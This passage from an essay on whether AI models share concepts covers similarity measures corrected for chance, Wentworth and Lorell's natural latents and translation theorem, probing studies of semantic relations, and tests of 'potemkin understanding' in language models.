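The scores also tend to be higher for larger networks, a problem that Gröger and colleagues set out to correct. According to *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where some of them work, they started by asking why a measure should find any similarity between two random networks that haven't been trained on any data.

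One reason is width, the number of neurons in a layer. Many measures make a table for each model of how similar every input is to every other, then compare the two tables. In a space with very many dimensions, random points are all about equally far apart, so each table shows every input as identical to itself and about equally unlike everything else, and two such tables look alike. For CKA, a common measure of this kind, the score expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons divided by the number of inputs. In the experiments on the Platonic hypothesis, that ratio reached 8.

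Measures that compare lists of nearest neighbours are much less affected. If we list ten neighbours for each of 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models will agree on 10/1,023 of the neighbours on average, or about 1%, however wide the models are.

The other reason is depth. Similar processing may occur in different layers of two models, as it did in Wilam's, so researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. If each comparison independently has a 1% chance of giving a high score by luck, two models with two layers each have about a 4% chance of at least one high score across their four comparisons. With 12 layers each, there are 144 comparisons and the chance rises to about 76%. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the comparisons are not fully independent and the real effect is smaller, but it still grows with depth.

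Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring what the same procedure gives when there is nothing to find:

1. Calculate the score in the usual way, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the right pictures, using the same shuffle for every layer, and calculate the score again.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times, and find the threshold that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
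4. Subtract the threshold from the original score, and divide by the difference between the threshold and the highest possible score. If the result is negative, count it as zero.

Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large pair scores 0.46 with a threshold of 0.40. The corrected scores are 0.20/0.90 = 0.22 for the small pair and 0.06/0.60 = 0.10 for the large pair. The large pair therefore looks more similar than the small pair only before the correction.

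When Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models, the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Their "Aristotelian" view is that models converge on neighbours but not on distances. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but not vice versa.

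You et al. pointed out that this comparison changes two things at once. Lists of neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, whereas CKA covers the whole space and depends on numerical similarities. To separate the two, they used a measure that covers the whole space but ignores exact distances. For each model, it finds the set of links that connects all the inputs with the least total length. With n inputs, this set has n − 1 links, and the score is the proportion of links that two models share.

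On this measure too, more capable models agreed more, and all 204 pairs agreed more than chance would explain. So the convergence that remains after the correction isn't only local. When You and colleagues also required the models to agree on distances, agreement on links weakened much as agreement on neighbours did.

### From whole spaces to one concept

Close agreement on neighbours doesn't show that two models share the concept FOX. Like Laakso and Cottrell's correlation, the score describes the whole space, so the models could disagree completely about a few pictures of foxes and still score highly. Even agreement about the foxes wouldn't show that the models share the concept, because an image model may group them together because of the barn in the photographs, and a language model because of the barn in the captions.

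In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) recorded how similar each of 162 image models takes 22,248 photographs of objects to be to one another, and broke down each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a number of zero or more, and two photographs count as similar if they have high numbers on the same dimensions. One dimension might have high numbers for animals, and another for red things. Because the dimensions are lists of numbers for the same photographs, we can compare them between models without a map from one activation space to another.

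Some dimensions reappeared in many models and others in hardly any. In 80% of the models, at least one dimension was in the most widely shared quarter and at least one was in the least shared. The shared ones were easier to understand. Volunteers could find no common theme in 78% of the dimensions at the low end of the sharing scale, compared with 4% at the high end, where most of the themes were kinds of object. Yet the dimensions peculiar to one model contributed as much to its overall pattern of similarities as the shared ones did. Two models can therefore share some concepts but not others, and we can't tell which from the score for the whole space.

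*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* comes closer to testing particular concepts, because it compares directions by their effects. For each word, this 2026 study identifies the direction in a model's layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. These directions form similar arrangements in image and language models, so a single rotation fitted on some of the words approximately aligns the two sets. A rotation preserves distances and angles, so the models' representations may be more alike in their effects than in the distances between their activations.

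The researchers also took a word's direction from a model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to the activations for part of an image in a model that handles both images and text. This changed which object the second model named, but only in the part of the image where they had added the direction. If the direction for "fox" makes another model output "fox", the two models' directions share an effect that an average over the whole space could not have shown. But the test covers only the object's name, so a direction that made the model output "fox" without affecting whether it inferred "mammal" would also pass.

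## Natural latents as a condition for translating between agents

We can fit a map between two networks' activation spaces and test it, but success on some inputs doesn't guarantee success on others. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for a condition that guarantees translation is possible, and call a variable that meets it a natural latent. "Latent" here means a hidden variable in a probabilistic model, not a component of an SAE. For example, when a doctor explains a fever and a rash by measles, the infection is a hidden variable because she observes only the symptoms.

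Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same two-part data, X₁ and X₂. Their models match on the probability of every combination of X₁ and X₂, but may explain the data with different hidden variables. Quine argued that theories can differ in this way and still agree on every prediction. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that knowing the value of his would be enough to work out the value of hers.

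Their answer uses two conditions on a variable Λ:

- **Mediation.** Once we know Λ, neither part of the data tells us anything more about the other. In symbols, P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) × P(x₂ | λ).
- **Redundancy.** We can work out Λ from either part alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can measure it very precisely in any reasonably large region of the gas, and once we know it, the exact state of one region gives us almost no further information about a distant one.

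The two conditions together are rather like harmony between introduction and elimination rules. Redundancy excludes variables that contain more than the parts have in common, and mediation excludes those that contain less.

### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell first prove that if Bob's variable meets mediation and Alice's meets redundancy, then hers is a function of his. They use diagrams, but there is a short argument for variables with finitely many values. Suppose that some value of Bob's variable left it open whether Alice's was "fox" or "dog". Then:

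1. Given Bob's value, X₁ might be data from which we would work out "fox".
2. Given Bob's value, X₂ might be data from which we would work out "dog".
3. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's value, so both of these could happen at once.
4. But by redundancy, X₁ and X₂ always give the same answer, so they can't both happen.

Bob's value therefore can't leave Alice's open.

The full theorem assumes that both agents' variables satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. The argument above proves the "if" direction. For the "only if" direction, Bob could use X₁ itself as his variable, since it trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ as well, and these two requirements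 together are the redundancy condition.

If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, it and the other agent's variable are functions of each other, and they differ only as Celsius differs from Fahrenheit. Otherwise, only the other agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, because Bob's may contain extra information.

The guarantee holds even if Alice's variable fails the mediation condition. As a reader points out in the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, a variable that always has the same value is a function of any other variable, so it translates perfectly but carries no information. Mediation excludes such variables unless the two parts of the data are independent.

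### How errors add up

Real data rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the departures in bits. One bit is our uncertainty about the flip of a fair coin. The mediation error ε_med is the amount of information that X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other once we know Bob's variable. The redundancy error ε_red is the most uncertainty about Alice's variable that can remain, on average, after we see one of the parts. They prove that:

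> uncertainty about Alice's variable, given Bob's ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives an algebraic proof. The idea is to take the uncertainty about Alice's variable that is left once we know Bob's, and split it into the part that remains after we also see X₁ and the part that X₁ removes. The part that remains is at most ε_red. The part removed is at most the information X₁ gives us about X₂, which is at most ε_med, plus the uncertainty about Alice's variable that would remain if we knew X₂, which is at most ε_red. Adding the three amounts gives the bound.

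The same post notes a philosophical difficulty. Uncertainty about Alice's variable given Bob's requires a joint probability for the two, but neither agent's model contains the other's variable. The difficulty doesn't arise in the exact case, where we can calculate Alice's variable from the data.

### Two batches of coin flips

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. She knows nothing about its bias, so she treats every probability of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Given the bias, the flips are independent, so the bias satisfies the mediation condition exactly.

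The other variable is the median of the first batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. The second batch nearly always has the same majority unless the bias is close to one half. On average, seeing only the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about that majority.

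But the majority isn't a natural latent, because it fails mediation. If we know only that heads outnumbered tails in the first batch, we can still predict the second batch much better after learning that heads came up 900 times in the first. The table compares some possible variables. The 0.06 is Wentworth and Lorell's figure, rounded, and the other nonzero values are estimates from a normal approximation.

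| Variable | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| a constant | 3.9 | 0 |
| majority in the first batch | 2.9 | 0.06 |
| bias, to the nearest tenth | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| number of heads in the first batch | 0 | 6.1 |

The number of heads in the first batch satisfies the mediation condition but clearly fails the redundancy condition. Suppose Alice uses this number as her variable, and it is 612. Bob uses the number of heads in the second batch, which is 598. They agree on the probability of every possible pair of batches, and each variable accounts for everything the batches have in common. But Bob can infer from his number only that Alice's is probably between about 554 and 642. So two agents can make the same predictions using variables that can't be translated into each other.

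*Approximately deterministic natural latents* describes a similar case, in which two long batches of rolls determine a die's bias "to reasonable precision". Rounding the coin's bias more finely lowers the mediation error but raises the redundancy error. Longer batches don't remove this trade-off, because they also share finer information about the bias. But if Carol knew that the coin landed heads either 90% or 10% of the time, both errors would be almost zero, since either batch would show which kind of coin it was. The conditions therefore fit sharply distinct kinds better than quantities that vary continuously.

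### When natural latents exist

An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value. A little noise can rule one out. Suppose two cameras each record whether a light is on. If they always agree, the state of the light is an exact natural latent. If one camera makes random errors 1% of the time, you can determine nothing but constants with certainty from either recording alone, and a constant doesn't explain why the recordings usually agree. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) relates the two conditions to older measures of common information and concludes that most distributions have no exact natural latent. In practice, therefore, the approximate version is the one that matters.

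There is also a looser kind of redundancy. In an example from a reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the temperature affects whether your mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Once you know about one, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from the other, but you can't work out the exact temperature from either. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent, whereas the translation theorem needs a latent that each part determines. We can get one here by dividing temperatures into those at which the mirror fogs and those at which it doesn't, provided that goose pimples appear at about the same temperatures.

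Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in 2025 that some such replacement always exists, but Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a fatal flaw in it. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) gives a new, computer-checked proof. It shows that, for two observables, the replacement's total error is at most 1,771 times the original's, and contributors to the discussion report lowering this factor to 96. Even with a factor of 96, an original error of 0.01 bits guarantees only that the replacement's error is below about one bit. The true factor may be much smaller, since the largest found in numerical searches in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Harwood and Gillen, 2026) was about 1.82.

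### What the conditions select

Mediation and redundancy are conditions on what we can infer from what, so we could use them to select the inferences that fix a concept. They also have a clear rationale, because if Bob's model explains how the parts of the data are connected, it must determine any variable that meets both conditions.

But what they select depends on how we divide the data. Suppose X₁ is the farmer's sightings of vixens last year and X₂ is her sightings this year. Someone who didn't know where the vixens lived could infer from either year's sightings that they live near the barn, and use that to predict the other year's sightings, so the natural latent includes this fact. If X₂ is instead sightings in the next valley, we can't infer from X₂ that the farmer's vixens live near the barn, so the natural latent no longer includes that fact. It still includes facts about what vixens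 eat and how they raise their cubs.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on some division into parts, but a theory of concepts would have to specify which one to use. The coin example raises the same problem. A single flip gives very little information about the bias, so the bias isn't redundant if we treat each of the 2,000 flips as a separate part.

The second division of the sightings gives a result that many inferentialists would like, but it includes too much for a theory of meaning. An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, suggests that the general properties of dogs are a natural latent between individual dogs. The corresponding variable for vixens would include every general fact we could learn from one group of vixens and apply to another, such as the usual litter size. Sellars's test also includes such facts.

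Suppose instead that the variable records only whether a particular animal is a vixen, and that the two parts are cells from its ear and its tail. Either cell reveals the animal's species and sex, so being a vixen meets redundancy. But it doesn't meet mediation, because the cells share the animal's whole genome, which is the natural latent. Being a vixen is a function of the genome, and so is being either a fox or a badger. Both will translate between agents, and the conditions give us no reason to treat one as a concept and the other as an arbitrary grouping.

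The criterion also counts variables as equivalent if they always occur together in the data, so it can't distinguish having a heart from having a kidney in Quine's example.

Translatability also doesn't show that Bob has Alice's concept. The proof allows his hidden variable to be X₁ itself, which could be a complete record of last year's sightings. Alice's variable is then a function of his, but he may never have noticed the pattern she uses. This particular problem doesn't arise if both variables are natural latents, because his then can't contain anything that hers leaves out.

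A further problem is how to connect natural latents over different data. In *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, Wentworth and Lorell observe that a marker's redness may be a natural latent over the marker's parts, and a car's redness over the car's parts. They ask what makes both of these redness. They present a theorem prompted by this question, but don't explain how to apply it to the marker and the car.

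### Agents whose predictions differ slightly

The farmer and the zoologist make different predictions about vixens in general, but the theorem requires them to agree only about the data in question. If the data describe the animals' appearance, the two could meet this requirement even if they disagreed about the animals' ancestry. This is an advantage over comparing whole inferential roles, where any disagreement means that two thinkers don't share the concept.

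However, the agents' predictions have to agree exactly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, another of Wentworth and Lorell's posts, describes a channel that carries a message of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise, and each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. By the usual measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, since that much evidence would persuade either of the other's view. Yet Alice's approximate natural latent is the million-bit message, while Bob's is a constant, both with errors of less than a billionth of a bit.

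A reader objected that this may be how concepts ought to behave, because a short report of a decisive experiment can also change how scientists divide up their subject. The objection seems right about Alice and Bob, who expect completely different things from the channel. But then a small difference on this measure doesn't guarantee that two agents' concepts translate. In the discussion of their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell say a version based on the lengths of computer programs avoids the problem.

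### Applying the theorem to networks

Wentworth and Lorell don't report testing the mediation and redundancy conditions on trained networks. They cite evidence that networks converge on similar representations, including work by Huh and colleagues, but similarity scores don't show that any variable satisfies both conditions. In the discussion of their paper, one of them warns that anybody trying to apply the work directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused" about it.

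When a language model continues a text, the first half affects the second only through the activations it produces. Under the model's own probabilities, those activations therefore satisfy the mediation condition exactly, and anything we could work out from either half alone is a function of them. But it is also a function of the first half itself, which satisfies the condition just as well. To learn whether the model has a concept, we would have to know whether it computes that function and uses the result, and the theorem doesn't establish either.

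## Testing concepts by the inferences a model makes

Language models answer questions, so we can also test for a concept by checking whether a model draws the inferences the concept is supposed to license. This test is close to Peacocke's idea that having a concept means finding certain transitions compelling, although an observer sees only the model's answers.

In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) told four language models that one kind of thing has a property with a made-up name, and asked whether another kind has it too. For example, given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable? The models' training data probably contained nothing about being daxable, so they had to rely on what they had learned about how dogs and corgis are related.

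In half of the 4,032 pairs, the second kind was a type of the first, as a corgi is a type of dog. The models answered correctly for 79–90% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also usually answered no when the premise and the question mentioned different properties, as when they were told that birds are daxable and asked whether robins have feps.

Many of the models' mistakes followed similarity. The models were more inclined to say yes when two kinds were similar, whether or not one was a type of the other. By one measure, for example, headlights are more similar to vehicles than hot-air balloons are, though only the balloons are vehicles. People do something similar. In a 1998 study that Rodriguez and colleagues cite, people extended a property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds. If this tendency showed that a model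 lacks the concept BIRD, it would also show that people lack it.

The method would detect the farmer's inference about the barn equally well. If she were told that everything living near her barn is daxable, she would conclude that vixens are daxable. Rodriguez and colleagues tested only whether one kind falls under another because they regard this as the relation that matters for passing properties from one kind to another. That choice is reasonable, but they made it before testing the models.

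### Semantic relations inside a model

A model's answers don't show how it stores the relations between kinds. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) looked for four such relations in the activations of three models. They took 1,000 pairs of words for each relation from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into neutral sentences such as "A and B are connected" and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the relation from a layer's activations. The table gives the probe's accuracy at the best layer. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

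| Relation | Example | Inference it supports | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| synonymy | happy, joyful | from either to the other | 49% | 54% | 74% |
| antonymy | happy, sad | from either to the denial of the other | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| hypernymy | dog, animal | from the first to the second | 54% | 56% | 75% |
| hyponymy | dog, beagle | from the second to the first | 58% | 64% | 84% |
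| none | dog, table | none | 55% | 68% | 93% |

All four relations bear on inference, but hypernymy and hyponymy most resemble the farmer's step from "vixen" to "mammal", which holds in only one direction. To test whether the activations encode direction, Diera and Scherp reversed the words in each pair and swapped the two labels. A probe that ignored word order would give the same label both times, so its two accuracies couldn't total more than 100%. For Llama, the probe scored 88% and 81% on the hypernymy pairs, and 89% and 65% on the hyponymy pairs. It therefore used the direction, though its accuracy differed between the two word orders.

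No word appeared in both the training and the test pairs, so the probe couldn't succeed just by memorising which words are general. But it could still have combined two simpler signals, whether the words are related and which is more general. Such a probe would label "kennel, animal" as hypernymy, although a kennel isn't an animal. Randomly chosen unrelated pairs would rarely expose this mistake, so the results don't show that the models represent the relation that licenses the inference.

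In GPT-2 and Llama, the probe could often tell synonyms, antonyms and unrelated words apart, even though their average closeness, measured by cosine similarity, was nearly the same through most of the network. This supports the earlier conclusion that a list of a word's neighbours tells us little about what we can infer from that word.

Diera and Scherp then looked for matching features in SAEs. For each relation, they chose the latents that a probe weighted most heavily, 256 out of 32,768 in Llama's case. When they added these latents to the activations for unrelated pairs, the share of pairs that the probe assigned to the relation rose by 66–79 percentage points. When they removed the latents from pairs that had the relation, the probe no longer assigned the correct label to 24% of synonyms, 35% of hypernyms, 41% of hyponyms and 62% of antonyms. Latents chosen at random had less than a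 tenth of the effect. In the two smaller models, the effects were weak or unstable.

So no single latent stands for "is a kind of". It is also unclear whether Llama uses the 256 latents as the probe does. Diera and Scherp chose the latents by their weight in the probe, so it isn't surprising that changing them changed the probe's decisions. Diera and Scherp limit their causal claims to the probe, but the causal similarity of two latents depends on their effect on the model's own output.

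### Tests based on Fodor's requirements

In an earlier study, *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), Lovering and Pavlick did look for effects on a network's own answers. They turned some of Fodor's conditions on concepts into four tests for networks that process images. They made up 18 words, such as "dax" and "blick", and defined each by a layout, a shape and a type of edge. A dax, for example, is a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. Because the words were new, these definitions are of the one kind that Quine accepted.

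| Test | What the network has to do | Result for the five networks |
|---|---|---|
| grounding | apply the right word to new images | about 98% correct |
| types | represent "vertical" in the same way whatever the shape and edge | well above chance |
| modularity | keep the shape and edge when the layout is erased | mostly passed |
| causality | confuse words that differ only in layout when the layout is erased | all failed |

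In the last test, Lovering and Pavlick erased the information about layout that a simple classifier relied on. The networks still distinguished words that differ only in layout. Perhaps a network has a separate representation for each whole word and doesn't use the parts when it chooses a label. It would be as if we had erased FEMALE from the farmer's concept VIXEN and she still never called a male fox a vixen. But the erasing method may also have been at fault, since it removed only one direction from the activation, and removing more damaged the other properties too. Lovering and Pavlick accept that they can't tell which explanation is right.

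Other studies have shown that the failure isn't general. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes one example in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a language model's activations, and the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. Rodriguez and colleagues later used a newer method to locate the parts of the activations that control whether a model extends a property from one kind to another. Those parts reflected both how similar the kinds are and whether one falls under the other, so the researchers could not cleanly separate the inference from the similarity.

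These results don't show that concepts have parts, because neither study tested whether a word's representation contains its definition. Even passing all four tests on "dax" would show only that a network can build a concept from parts when there is a definition to learn, and Fodor thought that very few ordinary words have definitions.

### Examples that fit more than one concept

Lovering and Pavlick knew what "dax" meant because they had defined it, but with ordinary concepts, researchers usually have to rely on examples. One method uses pictures the user has collected, some showing a concept and some not, to find the direction that separates their activations. Another finds the part of an image that a neuron responds to most strongly and matches it against a fixed list of labelled objects.

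Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that examples do not settle which concept a network has learned. Researchers reported that a network trained to recognise places such as airfields and hangars had developed a detector for aeroplanes. Räz says the detector may instead be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars, since both descriptions fit the same image region. If the list of labels includes "aeroplane" but nothing for shiny tubes, the method will assign "aeroplane" whichever description is correct.

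Räz distinguishes a concept's extension, the things it applies to, from its meaning. He says a network has the meaning if it represents some of the concept's inferential relations, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs and fur. This requires more than picking out the right pictures, and he thinks there is some evidence that networks meet the requirement. But he doesn't say which relations are needed, and one on his list for "cat" is only usually true.

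Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, also requires more than a response to examples. On this view, part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when instances are present and removing or changing it affects the tasks that require the concept. The second condition would help with the shiny tube if we knew which tasks require the concept of an aeroplane and not just that of a tube.

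Räz suggests two remedies. Researchers could use several independent methods and check whether the results agree, or they could make artificial data with labels for the intermediate concepts as well as the final classes. He points out that the second would need a "principled system" for choosing the labels.

Later work has made such labels easier to use but has not found a principle for choosing them. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) started with a list of relations, such as a person's city of birth, and trained an SAE to reserve one latent for each. In a test with six relations, they could switch GPT-2 from answering about one relation to answering about another in 94.8% of cases. But they warn that the neat match between latents and relations comes from their training method and may not reflect how the model itself is organised.

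### Keystone questions

We could try to avoid these problems by asking questions that nobody could answer correctly without the concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) define an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every relevant piece of text as a valid or invalid use of the concept. One interpretation is correct, and people's misunderstandings make up a limited set of others. They use the term "keystone" for a smallest set of questions that, answered correctly, rules out all of these misunderstandings.

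Suppose people misunderstand "vixen" in only two ways. Some think it means any fox, and others think it means any female of the dog family. The table shows which animals would count as vixens under each interpretation. It also includes a mistake that only a machine makes.

| Interpretation | Male fox by the barn | Female dog by the barn | Female fox in the next valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | no | no | yes |
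| any fox | yes | no | yes |
| any female of the dog family | no | yes | yes |
| only female foxes near the barn | no | no | no |

The questions about the male fox and the female dog form a keystone because any person who answers both correctly must have the correct interpretation. The machine also answers both correctly, but it doesn't classify a female fox in the next valley as a vixen. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the villages of painted façades that Potemkin is said to have built.

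Adding the third question would catch this machine, but we know to add it only because we thought of the machine's mistake. Unless something limits the possible mistakes, only the full set of questions is enough, which is Räz's problem with questions in place of pictures. With ten yes-or-no questions, correct answers to three leave 2⁷ = 128 ways to answer the other seven, and only one of these is entirely correct.

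Mancoridis and colleagues note that keystones work for language models if models can misunderstand a concept in exactly the ways that people can. Keystones would also work if models made only some of the human mistakes and no new ones.

### Defining a concept and using it

To test whether models make new mistakes, Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as a keystone. They tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as *haiku*, *Pareto optimality* and *sunk cost fallacy*. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After each correct definition, the researchers asked the model to judge whether examples fit the concept, write its own examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit.

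The models got about 40% of the writing and editing tasks wrong. They also misjudged about 28% of the examples, which Mancoridis and colleagues report as a failure rate of 0.55 because they doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

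All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates may be much lower for newer ones. The models' mistakes show a kind of misunderstanding peculiar to machines only if people wouldn't make the same ones. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, points out that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and criticises the study for not giving the tasks to people for comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think no person with the concept would make, but these don't show how often people fail the tasks.

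A more basic difficulty is that a system can fail to use a concept it has. A colour-blind man can explain that crimson is a shade of red and still pick the wrong coat when asked for the crimson one. Similarly, a language model trained mostly on written text may explain correctly what a rhyme is but fail to identify rhymes because it has trouble working out how words sound. Millière and Buckner point out more generally that a system may perform badly for reasons unrelated to the ability we want to test.

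Mancoridis and colleagues considered that a correct definition might be too weak a test of understanding. They also required models to judge some examples correctly, then checked whether they could get ten more right. This improved the results only modestly, so adding a few more questions of the same kind didn't solve the problem.

They also tested the models' consistency by asking each one to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later to judge its own answer. A larger group of nine models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, with rates from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. This is a problem for the definition of a keystone, which assumes that a system has an interpretation that gives one answer for each piece of text. If a model's answer depends on whether it is writing or judging, it may have no single interpretation to compare with ours, and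 we would have to test writing and judging separately.

Consistency isn't enough either. In another test, the models wrote new questions about a topic, answered them correctly or deliberately wrongly, and graded their own answers. O3-mini's grades didn't match the intended result about a third of the time, although it had hardly ever contradicted itself in the first test. The LessWrong post reports this contrast as unexplained.

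### Selecting inferences for a purpose

Anyone who writes a test has to choose which inferences to include. If we ask a model whether all vixens are mammals but not whether they all live near the barn, we have decided that the first inference matters more. WordNet's compilers made a similar decision when they recorded that a dog is an animal but not that it likes bones. Mancoridis and colleagues also make such a decision when they assume that each concept has a single correct interpretation. They separate concepts, which consist of general rules, from particular facts such as the year of Abraham Lincoln's birth. But a farmer could also take "vixens live near my barn" to be a general rule, so this distinction doesn't exclude it.

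We might justify the selection of inferences by what we want the system to do. Suppose two models differ only in that one infers "female" from "vixen" and the other applies the word to all foxes. If we want to sound an alarm when a fox approaches the henhouse, the difference doesn't matter, and we can count the two as sharing the concept. But it matters a great deal when we are choosing animals for breeding.

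Selecting inferences by purpose provides some of what the philosophers wanted. A purpose gives a reason for choosing some inferences over others, which Quine's arbitrary list K lacked. We can also state some purposes without first interpreting the system's words, since we can check whether the alarm sounds when a fox appears. If we require agreement on every selected inference, sharing a concept for a purpose is transitive, unlike similarity.

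But purposes don't separate meaning from belief. If the farmer wants help finding vixens at night, the inference about the barn may be the most useful one she has. A test for that purpose should include it, even though it is the inference we most wanted to exclude from the concept. The purpose explains why she cares about the inference, but not why it would make VIXEN the concept it is.

If the purpose is narrow, systems that have only part of the concept may also qualify. Freiesleben reports Florian Boge's view that networks develop "functional concept proxies", which support the same inferences as a concept in certain contexts but lack its relations to other concepts. A test limited to the henhouse would not distinguish such a proxy from the concept FOX. The difference matters only if someone uses the system to answer questions beyond the henhouse, such as one about foxes' ancestors.

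Such a selection seems principled enough for deciding whether one system can replace another in a particular job, but it is less suitable for deciding whether two speakers disagree. Suppose the farmer says there is a vixen in the henhouse and the zoologist says there isn't. If they share the concept, they contradict each other, and it would be strange if they did so for the purpose of protecting hens but not for the purpose of breeding foxes.

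We could try to remove this relativity by using the speakers' purposes instead of the tester's. The Schroeters do something similar when they ask what interests a tradition of using a word serves. For a network, we might look at the task it was trained on. But people use the word "fox" when protecting hens, classifying animals and telling stories, and a language model learns from all of these uses. We can't tell from its training which use should determine what belongs to the concept.
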